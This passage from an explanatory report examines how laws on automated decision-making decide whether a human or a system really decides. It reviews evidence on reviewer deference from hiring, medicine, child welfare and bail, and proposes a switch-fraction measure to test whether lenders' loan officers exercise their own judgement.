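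The consultation closed on May 29, 2026, but the guidance was apparently still not final in November. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an advertising report dated November 13, lists "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among the regulator's next steps (ADM stands for automated decision-making). Companies can treat the draft as a good indication of what the ICO will look for, but its criteria may change, and a court could interpret the statute differently. The ICO has reason to clarify the criteria. Its draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and its recruitment report found employers describing tools as decision support when the tools appeared to make the decisions.

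### Decisions that a human must take

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which also contains the presumption of employment for people who work through apps, partly avoids the question of whether a system really decides. Its rules on automated decision-making apply to systems that "take or support" decisions with significant effects on these workers, so a delivery company can't escape the rules by calling its software advisory.

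Under the Directive, only a human may restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or make any other equally harmful decision. Workers can ask for an explanation of decisions that a system made or supported, and can ask the platform to review them. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks, and if a decision infringed the worker's rights, it must correct the decision or pay compensation.

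A manager who confirms every deactivation with one click would be a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since no account would close without the click. Whether such a manager has "taken" the decision is the same problem that arose in Amsterdam, and the Directive does not define "taken". It does require that the people who oversee the systems have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for using that authority.

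The threat of discipline can keep reviewers from using their power to override a system, and most laws other than the Directive don't address it. Under the Directive, if a platform marked down staff for overrides, that would be evidence of a violation. However, the rule covers only digital labour platforms.

### The vendor's description in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, check past human decisions for unusual patterns without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory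 work.

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must assess whether it would "materially influence" decisions before anyone has used it, so the Act does not test how much control the system has in practice. The provider documents this assessment and must show it to regulators on request. Regulators can challenge a wrong classification, but the assessment is based on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by reference to the provider's instructions and marketing material. A provider can honestly say that its software only sorts job applications for a recruiter to read, even though a busy recruiter may then read only the first ten.

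The lender could not use this exemption in any case. A system on the high-risk list is always high-risk if it profiles people, and estimating an individual's creditworthiness is profiling. For such systems, the legislators did not trust anyone's account of how much the output influences the decision. In May 2026, EU governments confirmed changes to other parts of the Act, including the obligations and timetable for high-risk systems, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

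### Three American triggers

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring and promotion. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly, so the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

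A score's weight is a poor measure of its influence. Suppose an employer ranks candidates using an interview mark weighted at 60% and a software score weighted at 40%, both out of ten. The interviewers give everyone a seven or an eight, while the software's scores range from two to nine. The interview can then separate two candidates by at most 0.6 points and the software by up to 2.8, so the software largely determines the ranking. The employer could still say that the law does not apply, because the interview has the greater weight. Employers are also the first to judge whether the law applies to them, which affects how many comply.

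California's privacy regulator chose a test that focuses on the human reviewer. Its rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Businesses that already use such technology must comply from January 2027. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An officer with full authority who never reads the files therefore does not meet the test. The regulator dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision.

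California also has employment discrimination rules that cover systems which make a decision or merely "facilitate" a human one. An employer can be outside the privacy rules because a manager really decides, and still be responsible if the software that helped the manager discriminates.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a broader trigger. It covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one, which meant that the output assisted the decision and could alter its outcome. That test was easy to meet because almost any recommendation could change a decision, much as a right-to-control test can be met by a right that nobody uses. Legislators postponed the Act and, in May 2026, before it took effect, replaced it with a narrower law due to apply from January 2027. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means that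 the output must affect the outcome and be more than a minor factor.

### Measuring the system or the human

The table compares the triggers. The third column gives the party that has to establish the facts, or that classifies the system first.

| Law | Trigger | Who shows it | Evidence that counts | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision "based solely on automated processing" | The company must be able to demonstrate compliance | How closely outcomes follow the output; the reviewer's authority, competence and information | Control test |
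| UK GDPR | "No meaningful human involvement" | The company, under the same principle | The reviewer's activity and training; the extent of profiling | Control test |
| Platform Work Directive | A system takes or supports a significant decision | The platform must show that a human took the most serious decisions | Who took the decision; overseers' authority and protection | The advisory label makes no difference |
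| EU AI Act exemption | The system does not "materially influence" decisions | The provider assesses itself, and regulators can challenge it | Intended purpose; type of task; any profiling | Mostly the provider's description |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The tool substantially assists or replaces discretion | The employer classifies itself, and the city enforces | The weight given to the output | Partly the employer's description |
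| California privacy rules | The technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | The business classifies itself, and the state enforces | The reviewer's understanding, analysis and authority | Control test |
| Colorado's 2026 law | The technology materially influences a consequential decision | The deployer classifies itself, and the attorney general enforces | The output's effect on the outcome | Influence test |

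A human and a system can both influence the same decision, so whether a law applies can depend on whose influence it measures. If the lender's officers read each file and change their minds about one application in ten after seeing the system's recommendation, their involvement is meaningful, so Article 22 and the British and Californian rules would probably not treat the system as the decision-maker. But the system would still have changed a tenth of the outcomes, so a law like Colorado's might well apply. If the officers sign without reading, both kinds of law should cover the lender.

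An influence test suits duties that make sense whenever a system affects people, such as checking it for bias. But it doesn't identify who decides, so a law that used it to ban automated decisions would also ban a lot of useful advice from AI systems. Some rules, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, apply only if the system takes the human's place. To apply those rules, a regulator has to examine what the human does.

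The tests that examine the human also have a weakness, because a lender can prove that its officers attended a course, that its policy lets them override the system and that they had easy access to the full file, without showing that any of this affected a single application. Under the Californian rules, it must also show that the officers analysed the output, but they need never have disagreed with it. The German judges in *SCHUFA* did look at outcomes, but found only that low scores led to refusals "in almost all cases". None of these laws specifies how often outcomes may match the system's recommendations before a regulator should doubt that a human is deciding, or how to tell whether the human agreed with the system or merely obeyed it when they do match.

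## How often do human reviewers really decide?

Nobody has measured how often human reviewers really decide in automated decisions generally, and results from studies of particular workplaces vary widely. British employers appear to let software reject many job applicants while saying that managers decide. In a 2026 experiment, physicians often gave up their own answers after reading a language model's. But judges in Wisconsin made similar bail decisions with and without a risk score.

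### Who rejects job applicants?

The ICO, a British regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. The employers used software to score written applications, interview answers and psychometric tests, mostly early in recruitment and for jobs that attract many applicants.

Most of the employers regarded the software as decision support because hiring managers had to review the scores on a dashboard and manually choose who went through. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, concludes that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens,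 reads some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the rejections of red candidates as automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button.

The same system can therefore advise on one candidate and decide about another in a single recruitment round. An average over all candidates would hide this, so a regulator would have to look at rejections separately. The ICO also found that the conflict between saving time and reviewing properly was most noticeable in rejections. It gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending five minutes on each application would take more than 830 hours, and avoiding that work is one of the main reasons to buy the software.

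These findings are limited because the employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them. The ICO inferred what managers did from how the employers' processes worked, and it published no figure for how many rejected applications went unread. It also did not study outcomes, so careful managers might have rejected some of the red candidates anyway.

Organisations give a more reassuring account in surveys, but they may overstate how much review takes place. The employers in the recruitment study also believed their managers were reviewing candidates. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. In another survey, of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

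### Physicians who answered first

Experiments can show what reviewers would have decided without the system. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer of CORA, a language model that cites passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. After rating whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

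The physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time after seeing CORA's answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician resisted in 31 of 48 cases (65%). The physicians would have switched nearly every time if they had simply obeyed CORA, and never if they had ignored it.

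Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they found no support. These numbers are small, and the experiment did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated them generously because the answer had already persuaded them. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, and reconsidering alone might have corrected some of the 110 errors.

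Other trials suggest that doctors do not just copy language models. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to the now-old GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly alone. Doctors who had copied its answers would have matched its performance. In a second trial, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, which makes it unlikely that they accepted its answers automatically. A 2026 trial found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. But these trials compared average scores, which can improve even when some doctors give up correct diagnoses.

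The evidence of deference is stronger when researchers plant errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals, because the researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong.

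Evidence from real consultations is more limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some specialists received material prepared by a chatbot. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their clinical notes from those of specialists who did not receive it, and the tests and treatments the two groups recorded did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the physicians did not adopt the chatbot's assessments directly. The result does count against wholesale copying. But if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the specialists, the notes would look similar even when specialists relied on it.

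### Reviews that looked nominal

In 2023 ProPublica reported on a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to compare patients' diagnoses with the tests and procedures it would pay for. Cigna's doctors signed off on mismatches in batches, denying more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna replied that the system checked common, inexpensive procedures after patients had already received them, and helped it pay doctors faster. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the denials to proceed.

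Many of those claims may have deserved denial under the patients' policies. But the timing shows that no doctor assessed them individually, because nobody can open and judge a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

At naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth, the pressure on staff was more explicit. Its algorithm predicted how long elderly patients would need nursing-home rehabilitation. STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, which is about five hours on a 20-day stay. Former employees said staff who missed the target risked being disciplined or fired. UnitedHealth has said that the prediction is only a guide and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let patients' families pursue claims for breach of contract but dismissed other claims.

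If STAT's account is right, staff had the formal authority to disagree with the algorithm but could lose their jobs for doing so. The account doesn't show how many stays would have lasted longer without the target, so the algorithm's effect on patients remains uncertain.

Actual override rates are available for two European governments' systems. In 2014 Poland began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Officials at job centres could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Panoptykon's researchers suggested that officials may have lacked time or feared trouble with supervisors. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished the system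 in 2019.

In 2009, Catalonia's prisons introduced RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, among other things. La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that prison staff disagreed with its result in 3.2% of cases. Unlike the Polish system, RisCanvi was still in use in 2024, when Eticas, which audits algorithms, published a critical study of it.

Staff helped produce the software's results, so these rates don't prove that the software decided. Polish officials entered unemployed people's interview answers, and Catalan prison staff assess many of the risk factors that RisCanvi combines. A psychologist who has just rated a prisoner as impulsive and hostile will probably agree with a high-risk result. A Polish official who disliked the profile they expected a person to get could also have changed an answer on the interview form, and no one would have counted that as an override.

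### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Reviewers in Pennsylvania departed from their system much more often. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave the call screeners at its child welfare hotline a tool that scores each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The screeners decide whether to send someone to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

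A technical fault then caused the tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether screeners noticed. They examined 11,802 reports, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. Screeners referred for investigation only 66% of the cases the tool marked "mandatory", and 57% when the mark was a mistake.

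Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. Among cases that the tool should have marked "mandatory", the investigation rate was roughly the same whatever score it displayed. Follow-up visits suggested that the screeners had good reasons for choosing the cases they investigated. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered the family services in more than half of those whose score was too low and in 15% of the others.

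The tool did influence the screeners. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have marked "mandatory", and afterwards they investigated 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the screeners neither ignored the tool nor followed it blindly. The evidence is less conclusive than a planned experiment would be, because most of the errors were small and the fault did not affect cases at random. Screeners also investigated most of the cases the tool had marked by mistake, although some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

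*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a later study of the same tool, which found that its scores alone would have produced racially biased decisions and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding the tool.

### Bail decisions with and without a score

An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, directly measured how much a recommendation changes judges' decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a simple scoring formula, uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

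*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. Staff assigned the numbers in sequence, so whether the judge saw the scores was effectively random. In every case the judge had a police officer's account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record.

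*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they did not. Showing judges the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

The judges had good reason not to follow the recommendations more closely. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, and that following them automatically would have made the decisions worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would not have offended. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report similar final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, with modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people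 with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% got release without cash bail when the judge had the score, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Rates of new crime and missed court dates did not change significantly, nor did the number of days in jail.

Other research on courts has found similar results. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that pretrial detention in a large Texas county fell by 8.5% when judges began receiving risk scores, but that the effect disappeared within two months. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal justice, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But judges are unusual reviewers because they have high status and long experience of deciding alone. A loan officer with a sales target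 may behave quite differently.

### What a follow rate leaves out

Dane County's judges followed the recommendation in 75.5% of cases, but most of that agreement would have occurred anyway. The blind agreement rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer who has not seen the recommendation reaches the same result, was 69.9%.

The physicians' experiment shows the same pattern. Before seeing CORA's answers, the physicians gave the same right answer as CORA in 473 of 736 cases (64%). Afterwards, they did so in 577 cases (78%). Good advice raises the follow rate even when every reviewer thinks carefully, because reviewers are looking for the same right answers the system is designed to find. A lender that buys a more accurate system should expect its most diligent officers to agree with it more often.

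The override rates of 0.58% in Poland and 3.2% in Catalonia don't show whether the officials or the software decided. If Polish officials working alone would have chosen the same profile as the software in 99% of cases, they overrode it in more than half of the cases where they disagreed. If they would have chosen the same profile in only 60% of cases, they almost always accepted the software's choice when they disagreed. Poland's published rate is consistent with both possibilities, and nobody recorded what the officials would have done alone.

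Researchers have found several ways to fill that gap. They can ask the reviewer to decide before seeing the advice, as Chanda and colleagues did, then count how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) traces this measure to a 2012 review. Researchers can also withhold the advice at random or plant errors in it.

| Evidence | What it reveals about the reviewer's own judgement | Can it tell deference from agreement? |
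|---|---|---|
| ICO recruitment findings | Managers seldom examined low-scoring candidates | No, although a manager who never reads an application cannot independently agree with its score |
| Chanda and colleagues | Each physician's answer before seeing the advice | Yes, case by case, except that some may have changed their minds just by thinking again |
| Mammogram experiment | Accuracy with right and deliberately wrong suggestions | Yes, for wrong suggestions |
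| Cigna | An average of 1.2 seconds per claim | No, but it rules out individual review |
| naviHealth | Targets and threats of discipline | No, it shows only pressure to defer |
| Poland and RisCanvi | How often staff overrode the result | No |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Decisions on similar cases with right and wrong scores | Partly, because the errors were accidental |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Decisions in similar cases without the recommendation | Yes, on average, but not for any single case |

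A low follow rate can mislead as well. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child protection workers received an algorithm's risk scores. They did not investigate high-scoring children any more often than workers without the scores did. But children suffered less harm, apparently because the workers shifted their investigations towards children at greater risk in ways the score did not capture. A regulator who looked only for matches between scores and decisions would have concluded that the tool did nothing, when in fact it influenced the workers, who still made the decisions.

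### What pushes reviewers towards the system?

People seem to defer more when disagreeing takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. An employer that requires a written explanation for every override adds effort of this kind. Reviewers may still override the system often, as in Allegheny County, where screeners closed a third of the cases marked "mandatory" despite the approval rule. Nobody can say how many more they would have closed without the rule, because the county introduced it together with the score.

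The effect of time pressure is less clear than the Cigna case suggests. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one experiment in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. A hurried reviewer might ignore the advice and go with a first impression. But the people in these experiments had some time to think. With 1.2 seconds per claim or thousands of unread applications, a reviewer has no opportunity to form a judgement, so these findings hardly apply.

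Reviewers also need information that the system did not use, or at least a way to check what it did use. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that Allegheny's screeners caught errors partly because they had heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. Experience may also have helped, since the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, a skill their successors may lack. Both explanations are plausible, but the study could not test them.

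*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people tend to defer more when checking is difficult. Explaining the recommendation doesn't reliably fix this. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even with a visual explanation, and CORA's citations seem to have made some wrong answers more persuasive.

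It also matters when reviewers see the AI's assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged legal cases from witness testimony. When the AI's assessment was wrong, people who gave their verdict before seeing it were more accurate than people who saw it first. In the larger experiment, seeing a correct assessment first gave no significant advantage. An office that shows its staff the recommendation at the top of every file may therefore unintentionally encourage deference.

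Much less is known about how blame affects reviewers. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people answerable for their decisions reduced automation bias. That fits a reviewer who has to answer for every mistake, including those made by following the system. Loan officers who risk blame only for their overrides have an incentive to follow the system instead. This is an inference from the incentives, because none of these studies compared the two arrangements. The Dane County judges' decisions are some evidence that fear of blame doesn't always determine what reviewers do. A judge who releases someone the formula had marked for cash bail risks criticism if that person commits another crime, yet judges did this in 162 of the 232 decisions in which they rejected a recommendation they had seen.

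## What would a control test for AI look like?

A control test for advisory AI systems would have to be constructed, but the worker cases supply most of its elements. Like the reasoning in *Uber*, the test would suit only rules whose purpose would fail if the deployer could choose the system's label.

Under this constructed test, a regulator gives no weight to the deployer's claim that its system only advises. The regulator presumes that the system decides, and the deployer has to prove three things to show otherwise:

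- Departure: reviewers depart from the recommendation in practice when their own judgement differs from it.
- Capacity: reviewers have the time, competence and information to form that judgement.
- Freedom: departing from the recommendation costs reviewers nothing.

As with the ABC test, the deployer must prove all three conditions. Officers who overturned recommendations at random would often depart from them without exercising judgment, so a lender must also prove that its officers are able to judge the applications. Experts with the full file may still sign whatever the system recommends if they lose a bonus for disagreeing, so the lender must also prove that they are free to disagree. The burden falls on the lender because it holds the records. But a lender whose officers really decide can win by showing how they work, which would not help a firm that failed condition B of the ABC test.

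The closest existing proposal is *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft that suggests a standard way for banks to describe their AI agents, including how much each one does on its own. In one example, an agent checks a loan applicant's credit and fills in the application, but pauses for a person's approval before each entry. If the logs show that staff approve by reflex, the bank can't claim this level of human control, and the agent counts as more autonomous, "notwithstanding the software's configuration". Leggatt took a similar approach to Uber's contracts. But Hsu and colleagues don't specify how much reflexive approval is too much. They would look at how often staff reject or edit what the agent proposes, and a low rate may only mean that the agent is usually right.

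### From Uber's app to a lender's office

A lender can control its loan officers as indirectly as Uber controlled its drivers.

| What Uber did | What a lender might do | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Set the fares, which drivers could not raise | Set the score below which officers must refuse a loan | Departure |
| Hid the destination until pick-up | Show officers a score and a summary, but withhold the case file | Capacity |
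| Kept drivers and passengers from exchanging contact details | Stop officers from phoning applicants | Capacity |
| Warned drivers who declined trips, and logged them off | Set output targets that officers can meet only by accepting recommendations | Capacity and freedom |
| Used ratings to decide which drivers to remove | Score officers on how often they agree with the system | Freedom |

A decision threshold resembles Uber's fares only if officers must follow it. If they may approve an applicant who falls just below the line, the threshold is a starting point for their own judgement.

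The lender's controls also count only if they push officers towards the system's recommendation. If managers order officers to refuse a fifth of the applicants whom the system would approve, the officers lose much of their discretion to their managers, and the system has less influence than before. A regulator examining the lender therefore has to check which way each control pushes, whereas a court deciding whether a driver is a worker can treat all of a firm's controls as pointing the same way.

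### Time, information and the price of disagreeing

Training certificates and job descriptions prove little about an officer's daily work. A lender could use three measures from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test. The paper pairs each requirement for a human reviewer with something an auditor can measure. For time, the auditor compares how long reviewers take with how long they have. For information, the auditor checks decision records for missing evidence. For competence, the auditor plants faults and counts how many the reviewer catches without the machine's help.

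Average review times can mislead. An officer who spends 20 minutes on each of ten files and five seconds on each of the other 90 averages about two minutes a file. A regulator would need the whole distribution of review times, which Hsu and colleagues include among their indicators.

A workable test is that disagreeing with the system takes no more effort and carries no more risk for a loan officer than agreeing. No lender could prove that disagreeing takes no effort and carries no risk, because officers have to think of a reason and the lender must be able to discipline one who approves loans for friends. If the lender questions officers whose overrides lead to unpaid loans, it should also question those who made equally bad loans by following the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and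 auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Equal paperwork removes one incentive to agree, but it slows down every file, and officers may paste in stock phrases.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language model applications, notes that oversight also depends on the institution's willingness to accept the consequences of an override. Personnel records could show whether a lender is willing. Officers who override often should have the same pay and promotion prospects as colleagues whose loans perform equally well. If former employees are right that naviHealth staff risked their jobs by straying from the algorithm's predictions, the company would have failed this part of the test.

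### The switch fraction

Departure is harder to prove, because a regulator needs the blind agreement rate as well as the follow rate. If *F* is the follow rate and *G* is the blind agreement rate, the switch fraction is:

*S* = (*F* − *G*) / (1 − *G*)

Without seeing the recommendation, officers would match the system in a share *G* of cases and differ from it in the other 1 − *G*. If seeing the recommendation never turns agreement into disagreement, the cases in *G* still match, and any further matches are cases in which the officer would have differed. These further matches make up *F* − *G* of all cases. Dividing by 1 − *G* gives *S*, the share of disagreements that ended as the system recommended. *S* is 0 if officers always keep to their own view and 1 if they always give way.

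Take two lenders, Ash and Birch, with 10,000 applications each. Officers at both follow the system's recommendation 97% of the time.

| | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate, *F* | 97% | 97% |
| Blind agreement rate, *G* | 80% | 96% |
| Cases in which officers alone would have differed | 2,000 | 400 |
| Of these, cases that ended as the system recommended | 1,700 | 100 |
| Of these, cases that ended as the officer would have decided | 300 | 300 |
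| Switch fraction, *S* | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The lenders Ash and Birch both logged 300 overrides, so a regulator who counted only overrides could not tell them apart. Yet the system prevails in most disagreements at Ash, while the officers prevail in most at Birch. The formula gives about 0.19 for the judges in the Dane County bail experiment.

### When advice backfires

Economists use the same formula to measure persuasion. In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee (2018) use the example of Fox News and votes for Republican candidates. Their "persuasion rate" is the share of people not otherwise voting Republican who would do so after watching the channel. It leaves out viewers who would have voted Republican anyway, much as *S* leaves out cases in which the officer already agreed with the system. Jun and Lee derive the formula by assuming that the message never dissuades anyone.

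That assumption can fail, because an officer might reject a recommendation out of resentment of the software or reach a different answer on a second reading. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) shows that the formula then gives only a lower bound on the true switch fraction, and an underestimate favours the deployer.

This hardly matters for Ash, whose true switch fraction must lie between 0.85 and 1, but it could matter a great deal for Birch. All 300 of Birch's overrides could come from officers who would have agreed with the system if they had not seen its advice. In that case, the officers who originally disagreed would have switched in all 400 cases, and Birch's true switch fraction would be 1. This is far-fetched, but totals alone can't rule it out. Birch would need a record of each officer's judgement before and after seeing the recommendation.

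### Where the measures come from

Researchers who study reliance on AI usually collect such records. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, defined both the switch fraction and the "agreement fraction", which is the same as the follow rate. They asked people to predict whether a speed dater would want to see a date again, showed them a model's prediction and let them revise their own. Because they had each person's first and final predictions, they could count switches directly.

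Before seeing how the model performed, people followed it more often if they were told it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they were told a lower figure or none. The predictions were identical. A lender that tells its staff that its system is highly accurate may therefore raise *S* without changing any recommendations.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In some of the experiments, different people answered with and without the advice, so the data didn't show individual switches. Berger and colleagues estimated how often people switched by dividing the change in agreement by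 the largest change possible, as the formula for *S* does.

The switch fraction suits decisions with a few fixed outcomes. When the decision is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far someone moves from a first answer towards the advice. Suppose a loan officer would lend $10,000, the system recommends $6,000 and the officer settles on $7,000. The officer has moved $3,000 of a possible $4,000, so the weight of advice is 0.75. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* traces the measure to the psychologists Nigel Harvey, Ilan Fischer and Ilan Yaniv, and puts the typical average at 0.3. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advice that seemed poor and 48% towards advice that seemed good.

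None of these measures shows whether following the advice was wise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, makes this criticism of both the agreement and switch fractions. Many recent studies therefore separate disagreements by who was right. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The physicians who consulted CORA did about equally well on both.

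### What blind review costs

A lender's log gives *F* for every case, but *G* has to come from a sample. Suppose Ash and Birch each draw 500 cases at random for blind review and treat *F* as known. The rough 95% range for *S* is 0.82 to 0.87 at Ash, and from below zero to about 0.48 at Birch. A share can't be negative, so the lower end means only that the sample is consistent with no switching. Birch's range is wide because its officers rarely disagree with the system, so 500 blind cases would contain only about 20 disagreements.

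At ten minutes a file, 500 cases take about 83 hours. Birch would need about 5,400 cases and 900 hours to narrow its range to roughly 0.1 either side of 0.25. The test therefore takes longer for the lender with the better claim to pass it. Birch could reduce the hours by drawing more of its sample from borderline applications, where most disagreements probably arise, and weighting the results to match its normal mix of applications.

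Lenders could run blind reviews in several ways. Hiding the recommendation in some live cases, as court staff did in Dane County, denies those applicants any benefit from the system's advice. Giving decided files to another officer avoids delays but duplicates work. A lender could also have officers record a judgement before they see the recommendation. Every switch would then be visible, so the formula would be unnecessary, but recording a judgement first may change how officers behave. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people became 18% less likely to switch each time the length of their first deliberation doubled. Officers might therefore look more independent than they normally are if a lender used this procedure only during an audit, though using it for every application might make them more independent in practice.

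Berger and colleagues favour separating human and AI judgments more thoroughly. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI system judge each case independently, and a second person breaks any tie. This was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. No human sees the AI's recommendation before judging, so a lender using this method would be very unlikely to fail a test of whether its staff depart from those recommendations. But the first person has to assess every file properly, and the second was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

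### Where to set the threshold

No value of *S* marks the point at which a system begins to decide. People who are free to decide for themselves sometimes switch in more than half of disagreements, so a system that prevails in most disagreements isn't necessarily deciding. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* switched in 42.9% of disagreements. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tested advice from three AI systems at once, found average switch fractions from 0.28 to 0.84, depending on the task and on whether the systems agreed with one another. Few of these results come from professionals (20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices), so they don't establish what is normal for a loan officer.

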